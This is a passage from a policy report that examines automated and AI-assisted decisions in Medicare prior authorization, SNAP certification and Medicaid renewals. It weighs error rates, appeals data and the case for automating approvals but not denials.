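| Refusals by two of the companies in three months | More than 20,000 | Doesn't show how many were wrong |
| Change in steroid injections, January to June | Down 15.0% | Doesn't show whether patients needed them |
| Change in the other targeted services | Down 19.5% | The same |
| Appeals and reversals | No comprehensive figures | – |

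The Texas figures appear in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which notes that approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%. WISeR targets services that CMS already suspects of waste, so a lower rate is not surprising. The rise from 62% to 84% is harder to interpret. If clinicians approved those cases before anyone received a refusal, the review was working. If doctors had to contest a refusal first, more than half of the initial refusals were later reversed.

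A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* found the fall in procedures by comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Co-author Hannah Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Some doctors may also have stopped ordering the procedures to avoid the paperwork, and the patients affected wouldn't appear in any count of refusals.

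In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal of WISeR. Opponents may try again through the spending bill that Congress needs to pass by December 11. CMS has considered extending the model to more services. A 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Adding them would make delays far more dangerous.

### The case for automated review and the case against

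Insurers have good reasons to check what they pay for. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so a doctor can earn more by ordering care that does little good. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticising WISeR. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the program's spending. Many of these payments resulted from honest mistakes or missing documents. Refusing to pay for an unnecessary procedure may also protect the patient from injury.

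Software can approve a clear request in seconds and apply the same criteria to every patient, whereas two nurses might disagree about the same case. These advantages are strongest for approvals, because applying a flawed rule consistently also repeats its errors.

Medicare can reduce some of the waste more simply by changing what it pays for skin substitutes, without making anyone with back pain wait for an injection. In 2024, skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the services WISeR covers, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

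TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics object to secret software, the payment scheme and clinicians' tendency to defer to AI under heavy workloads. The Texas company, Cohere Health, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Automating approvals is much safer than automating refusals, but software that approves the easy cases still affects the others. The clinician sees only the requests that the software didn't approve, and she may take that as a sign that something is wrong with them. Insurers could weaken this effect by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling her which ones.

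WISeR is amber as CMS designed it, because a clinician has to decide each refusal. It becomes red if clinicians sign refusals without reading the records. CMS could check for this by publishing how long clinicians spend on refusals and how often they overrule the software.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

Critics often cite the share of refusals that insurers reverse on appeal. The House Democrats' letter cited a 2018 report by the federal health department's inspector general, which found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of the refusals that people appealed. Patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of refusals, so this doesn't mean that 75% of all refusals were wrong.

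For every 10,000 refusals, about 100 went to appeal and the insurer reversed 75. Nobody re-examined the other 9,900, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.75%, if all of those were right, to 99.75%, if all were wrong. The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit has the same weakness, since the plaintiffs themselves say hardly anyone appeals.

As with Michigan's unemployment appeals, the reversal rate probably overstates the share of all refusals that were wrong, because people with strong cases appeal more often and some bring new evidence. But a frail patient whose nursing-home coverage ends in two days may be too weak to appeal, even if her case is strong. If she has already gone home early, a later reversal also does little to help her recover.

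A random sample avoids most of this uncertainty. In 2022 the inspector general reported that 13% of a sample of refused requests from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 1,300 of every 10,000 refusals would be wrong, and an appeal system like the one in the 2018 report would correct at most 75 of them. The comparison is rough because the two reports cover different years, but it shows that appeals can overturn a high share of the refusals they review even when most refusals are correct, and still leave most of the wrong ones in place.

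CMS could audit WISeR the same way. Clinicians with no financial stake would read the full records behind a random sample of refusals in each state, including those nobody appealed. They should also contact some patients whose doctors gave up after one refusal, to find out whether they ever got the treatment.

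## Benefit decisions without a caseworker

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a treatment still has the rest of her coverage, but a benefit agency's mistake can end all of it or take away her whole food budget. US benefit programs generally leave more to software when a benefit continues than when it stops, though the methods differ. SNAP reserves the formal decision for civil servants, while Medicaid agencies renew many people's coverage automatically.

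### Who may certify a SNAP household

Section 11(e)(6)(B) of the Food and Nutrition Act of 2008 requires merit staff to certify each SNAP household, which means deciding whether it is eligible. Agencies must hire merit staff for their ability and protect them from political pressure, so the official who decides whether a family gets SNAP benefits shouldn't owe her job to a politician or a contractor. She also makes judgments that a calculator can't, such as whether to believe an explanation for missing wages.

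Software can do much of the work around a caseworker's decision. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service memo *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, revised in February 2025, gives states four routes to using automation.

| What the state wants to use | What it must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bot for work that the eligibility system or non-merit staff may already do | Notify USDA of a major change | Loading scanned documents into the system |
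| AI, or automation that the memo doesn't list | Get USDA's approval | Flagging case records for extra review |
| Automation that departs from the regulations | Request a waiver | Skipping a step that the regulations require |
| Automation that conflicts with the Act | Request a demonstration project, with a robust evaluation and no net cost | Probably, software that certifies households by itself |

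The memo doesn't have the force of law, but the merit-staff requirement and the regulation on major changes do.

Several states already use bots, which follow fixed rules, to keep benefits going. Many households have to report between renewals whether anything has changed. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, bots process reports that show no changes. If a report is incomplete or shows a change, the bot creates a task for a merit worker. Georgia's bot fills in some renewal applications and marks any mismatches, but a merit worker reviews the case and certifies the household.

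Texas also uses a bot to stop benefits. It compares death records with the eligibility system and, if it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, sends a notice of adverse action. USDA's advice against letting AI end benefits doesn't cover this bot, which only follows fixed rules. It is still red by the colours used here because nobody judges the case first. A correct match leaves little to judge, but death records can be wrong, and a living person listed as dead would have only the notice to warn them. A phone call before the case closes would take little time and catch most of these mistakes.

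A state that wants to use AI has to explain how the AI will affect access to the program, merit staff's duties, security and privacy. It must also show how it will limit bias, monitor accuracy and, if a household appeals, audit what the software did in that household's case. The audit requirement is especially useful to claimants, because a family can't learn from an average accuracy rate why its own benefits changed.

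Michigan's case-reading tool appears to need this approval because it flags cases for extra review. The requirement is less clear for chatbots. The memo lists Kentucky's chatbot for general questions among the changes that need only a notification, but a generative chatbot is also AI, so a state would be wise to ask for approval.

### The offer to test non-merit staff

In March 2025 the federal personnel office told states they could choose how to staff their programs unless another law requires a particular method. The Food and Nutrition Act requires one. As of May 14, 2026, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service was still reviewing how the advice relates to the Act (*Merit Personnel and Waivers*, 2026). Meanwhile, it invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify households.

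The offer covers people, such as a contractor's employees, so it doesn't let software certify anyone. But under the 2025 memo, a bot can take over permitted work from non-merit staff after only a notification. If a contractor's employees could certify households, a state might argue that a bot could too.

A contractor paid a fixed fee per case would have a strong reason to replace its employees with software. USDA's rules would limit this, since a demonstration project permits only what the agency approved, bots must still comply with the merit rules, and AI needs separate approval. But because the incentive would remain, the project's terms should specify whether a person has to make each decision.

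### How Medicaid renews coverage automatically

A Medicaid agency must try to renew an enrollee's coverage using data already available to it, called an ex parte renewal, before it asks her for anything. If the data don't show that she still qualifies, the agency sends her a form with the known details filled in and gives her at least 30 days to return it.

When a data check can't confirm that a Medicaid enrollee is still eligible, the agency sends them a form asking for information, and their coverage continues until the agency finds them ineligible. This protects people whose records are out of date, as long as they receive the form and can answer it. If the form doesn't come back, the software in most states closes the case, so Medicaid automates some terminations of coverage as well as renewals.

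Automatic renewal doesn't require generative AI. A language model is more useful for cases a fixed rule can't settle, such as when the only proof of income is a photographed letter from an employer.

### The order of steps under the new work requirement

From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they do at least 80 hours a month of work, community service or job training, or that they are enrolled in education at least half-time. A monthly income of $580, equal to 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. The law exempts many people, including parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women and people who are "medically frail".

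CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) is an interim final rule, which took effect on July 31 while CMS was still collecting comments. As published on June 3, it requires states to take these steps:

1. Check the available data, including payroll records, SNAP files and the past 12 months of medical claims. The state must keep checking until it can verify that the person complies or is exempt, or until it runs out of sources.
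2. If the data don't settle the matter, send a notice of noncompliance and give the person 30 days from receipt to respond.
3. Before refusing her, check whether she qualifies for Medicaid on another basis.
4. Refuse or end coverage in writing, with reasons and the right to a hearing. Someone already enrolled must get at least 10 days' notice before her coverage ends.

If a notice is dated March 1, CMS assumes it arrives on March 6. The woman then has until early April to respond, and the state must keep covering her in the meantime. If she doesn't show that she complies or is exempt, and doesn't qualify in another way, her coverage must end by May 31.

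PHI (2026), a non-profit that works on behalf of home care and other direct care workers, notes that CMS republished the sections on verification and noncompliance in full on June 29. States should therefore build their systems from the corrected text.

The rule allows states to automate the data checks or have workers do them by hand. CMS also discusses algorithms that use medical claims to score how ill someone is. A score above a set level could establish that a person is medically frail and therefore exempt from the work requirement. A lack of claims can't establish that someone isn't frail, because they may have a new diagnosis or may not have seen a doctor while uninsured. In states that choose to offer hardship exceptions, anyone living in a qualifying disaster area gets one automatically.

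These provisions let software help an enrollee without treating a gap in the data as proof against her. The notice period protects her less, because software could send the notice, count the days, check for other kinds of eligibility and close the case without a caseworker opening the file.

The notice procedure also doesn't cover everyone who loses coverage. At renewal, a state can choose to send the notice of noncompliance only after the ordinary renewal form has failed to settle whether the woman meets the work requirement. If the state also lacks proof of where she lives and she doesn't return the form, it can close her case under the ordinary renewal rules without sending that notice. She still gets notice of the closure and can ask for a hearing.

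Application forms can also miss people who are exempt from the work requirement. If an applicant declares that she doesn't meet the requirement, a state may accept this without checking further. CMS acknowledges that many family caregivers don't think of themselves as caregivers. A woman who looks after her disabled mother might say that she does no work, not realising that this care exempts her. A plain question such as "Do you regularly help a relative who is ill or disabled?" would help more than a language model that summarises her incomplete answers.

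A state that isn't ready can ask CMS for an exemption of up to six months. CMS can extend it, but not beyond the end of 2028. Officials who doubt a new tool can therefore ask for more time instead of launching it untested, but they have to show that they are making a good-faith effort to comply.

### What the Coalition for Health AI recommends

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit with members from across health care, published two guides for states and their software suppliers shortly before the federal rule. *AI for Medicaid Adjudication* covers people already enrolled, and *AI for Medicaid Enrollment* covers new applicants.

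CHAI wants states to use their contracts and governance rules to prohibit fully automated denials and disenrollment. A trained caseworker should make the final decision before any adverse action. The caseworker should have access to the underlying information and authority to override the software. If wage data are missing or 60 days old, for example, the system should mark the case as uncertain and wait for someone to review it. It should never deny coverage by default because data are missing or contradictory.

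The guide also suggests routing cases by the software's confidence.

| Confidence that the person is eligible | Suggested next step |
|---|---|
| 95% or higher | Streamlined approval |
| 80–94% | A person confirms the result |
| Below 80% | The agency asks for more information |

None of the three outcomes is a refusal, which fits the guide's other advice. But these thresholds are examples, and CHAI reports no test of them. A language model can give a confidence of 95% and be right much less often. Even if its scores are accurate, one in 20 people who score exactly 95% would be ineligible. Before using the scores, an agency should have staff decide several hundred old cases without seeing the scores, then check how often the software was right at each confidence level.

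For each case, the agency should keep the data the software used, the version of the model or rules, the output, any override and the human decision. Without the version number, an agency that discovers a faulty update may be unable to find everyone the update affected. CHAI also recommends using fixed rules instead of AI for simple, predictable tasks and letting applicants choose human help without a penalty.

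The adjudication guide explicitly bans automated denials, but some passages are worded more loosely. One stresses human review of "potential low-confidence denials", and another would block automated adverse actions when uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. A supplier could read these as permission to automate denials when the software's confidence is high. A state should therefore copy the ban into its contract and leave out the looser wording.

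The advice never to deny by default also has a legal limit. If an enrollee doesn't respond to the notice of noncompliance and doesn't qualify in another way, federal law requires the state to end her coverage. Before closing her case, the state can still have a caseworker look for unread documents, a returned letter or signs of an exemption.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Offers Guides for Responsible AI Use in Medicaid Eligibility*, experts from more than 40 health organizations informed the guides. The group's leaders were the national association of community health centers, the insurer Centene, the technology group HealthTech 4 Medicaid and the care company Pair Team. Members voted on each recommendation, discussed those that drew objections, and dropped any that two-thirds voted to exclude.

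The published list of participants doesn't include a state Medicaid agency. Many participants, such as health centers and insurers, lose income when patients lose coverage. This gives them a good reason to take wrongful closures seriously, but it also means the guides contain little about how a state with too few caseworkers should pay for the reviews.

### Testing the rule "automate approvals, not denials"

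Suppose a state's software renews 60,000 people's Medicaid coverage and closes 10,000 cases. If 2% of the renewals and 5% of the closures are wrong, the software makes more than twice as many wrong renewals (1,200) as wrong closures (500).

| | Automatic renewals | Automatic closures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 60,000 × 0.02 = 1,200 | 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 |
| Who bears most of the harm | Taxpayers, who pay for people who don't qualify | People who qualify but lose coverage |
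| How the error comes to light | New wage data, the next renewal or an audit | A refusal at the pharmacy, an appeal, a new application or an audit |
| What correction can achieve | Stops further spending | Restores coverage, but not the care people missed |

CMS puts annual Medicaid spending on adults in the group most affected by the work requirement at about $200 billion for roughly 20 million people, or $10,000 each. At that average, 1,200 wrong renewals would cost $6 million over six months. The 500 wrong closures would appear in the budget as a saving of $2.5 million over the same period.

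For the 500, the loss could be much greater than the state's saving. A woman might stop taking insulin and end up in hospital. If the state wrongly found that she hadn't met the work requirement and closed her case, she also couldn't get the federal tax credit that makes private insurance affordable.

Reviewing the closures also catches more errors per hour. Suppose a caseworker takes 15 minutes to review a case and catches 70% of the errors. Reviewing all the closures would take 2,500 hours and prevent 350 wrongful ones, or one for every seven hours or so of work. Reviewing all the renewals would take 15,000 hours and catch 840 errors, or one for about every 18 hours. With limited staff, the state should review the closures first.

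The result depends on the error rates. If only 0.1% of closures were wrong, staff would spend about 350 hours for each wrongful closure they prevented. A state might then reasonably prefer a quicker check, such as a phone call, to a full review. But the state would need a large audit to establish that its error rate was that low, and the people most likely to lose coverage by mistake may be the hardest to reach.

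The state should audit renewals and closures separately. In a sample of 300 from all 70,000 decisions, only about 43 would be closures, and about two of those would be wrong. A sample of 300 closures would contain about 15 wrong ones, enough to look for a common cause. The state should also count the people who return to Medicaid within three months of a closure. Some will have regained eligibility after losing it, but others never lost it, and the original mistake can go unnoticed when they reapply.

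### Debts, error charges and slow queues

The case for automatic approvals is weaker in SNAP than in Medicaid, because a household that receives too much SNAP usually has to repay it, even if the agency made the mistake. If software overpays a household by $50 a month for six months, the household would owe $300 that it may have already spent on food. The software should therefore use confirmed data on income and household size, and the agency should quickly correct any wrong amount it finds. A notice listing the wages the software counted would help the household spot a mistake before the debt grows.

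States also have a financial reason to prefer refusals, because the SNAP error rate that will soon affect their costs doesn't count families they wrongly turn away. A state that pays $1 billion a year in benefits could owe $50 million if its rate rose from just below 6% to just above it. An official there might sensibly hesitate to automate approvals, even if most applicants would benefit.

This is a good reason to test approval software carefully, but the charge doesn't make wrongful refusals less harmful. A state could publish its own estimate of wrongful refusals beside the federal error rate, so legislators see both. Otherwise, staff who make approvals harder may appear to be improving accuracy.

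Automatic approvals can also leave everyone else in a slow queue. If software can't settle 10,000 cases a month and staff can handle only 8,000 of them, the backlog grows by 2,000 a month and reaches 12,000 after six months. Many of the people waiting will have cash jobs, irregular hours or a recent illness that doesn't yet appear in the claims data, so people in harder circumstances wait weeks for an answer that someone with a steady payroll job gets in seconds.

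The delay matters more for a new Medicaid applicant, who has no coverage while she waits, than at a renewal, when coverage continues until the state decides. States normally have 45 days to decide applications like hers, but the interim rule lets them take longer when the 30-day notice makes that deadline impossible to meet. For example, if she applies on January 4 and the state dates its notice January 25, the 45 days end on February 18, but she has until the end of February to respond.

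A state should therefore use the staff time it saves on approvals to shorten the queue, rather than cut those jobs as soon as it adopts the software. CHAI suggests using software to move urgent cases forward, such as those of pregnant women or people awaiting surgery. This could help, but someone should also review the oldest cases every week. If the software ranks a case too low by mistake, the applicant may wait as long as she would after a refusal, but with no decision to appeal.

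### What merit staff could do instead

Martin and colleagues at Stanford want scrutiny to rise with the software's autonomy. Applying this idea to SNAP would change the role of merit staff. A merit worker now has to certify a simple case even when software has prepared it and every record agrees. If she approves 200 of these a day, her signature probably protects nobody, and she has less time for a family whose records conflict.

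Alternatively, software could certify households when confirmed data and fixed rules settle every question. Merit staff would decide all other cases, including every refusal, reduction and closure, so accountable officials would still make the decisions that most need judgment. Staff would also audit samples of the automatic approvals, approve changes to the rules and have the power to stop the software.

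The Food and Nutrition Act probably doesn't allow this arrangement without a demonstration project. A useful trial would randomly assign simple renewals to software or to merit staff, then compare wrong payments, waiting times and lost benefits. It should also measure what happens to the difficult cases, since the main purpose is to free staff to work on them. USDA's offer to test non-merit staff wouldn't show which cases need a person, because it would replace one group of people with another.

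Advocates such as Osman and colleagues, who have seen states use algorithms to cut disabled people's care, have reasons to resist even this limited version. A state could introduce software that only approves benefits, reduce its staff, and later change a setting to let the software close cases. By then, the state might have too few caseworkers to return to human decisions.

Automation can also make a harmful policy cheaper to enforce. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) argues that Medicaid work requirements don't increase employment and cause people to lose coverage, which damages their health and finances. Georgetown CCF objects in *CCF Submits Comments on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Interim Final Rule* (2026) that the rule goes well beyond what Congress required. But CMS cites evidence that employment improves health, and expects the requirement to encourage employment. The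 advocates are criticizing the policy, not the software, but efficient software could increase the harm they describe.

The interim rule lets states check compliance more often than at each six-month renewal. Suppose each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly ending an eligible person's coverage. About 1% of eligible people would lose coverage by mistake each year with two checks, and about 2% with four. In a state with 500,000 eligible adults, doubling the checks would mean about 5,000 more wrongful losses a year, even if the software's accuracy stayed the same.

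This argument is much stronger against automatic closures and extra checks than against automatic approvals. If the requirement stays in force and states refuse to automate, people would have to prove by hand what the state's records already show, and more of them might lose coverage over missing paperwork. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Could Help to Implement Health Policy* describes an August 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum* suggesting that AI could help states keep eligible people enrolled.

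A state could write that purpose into its contract with the supplier. Between renewals, the software could look for new exemptions and record them, but not start the noncompliance procedure. At renewal, it could either confirm that someone meets the work requirement or send the case to a caseworker. The contract should also require a public decision by the agency before anyone gives the software the power to close a case, so that a routine update can't add that power.
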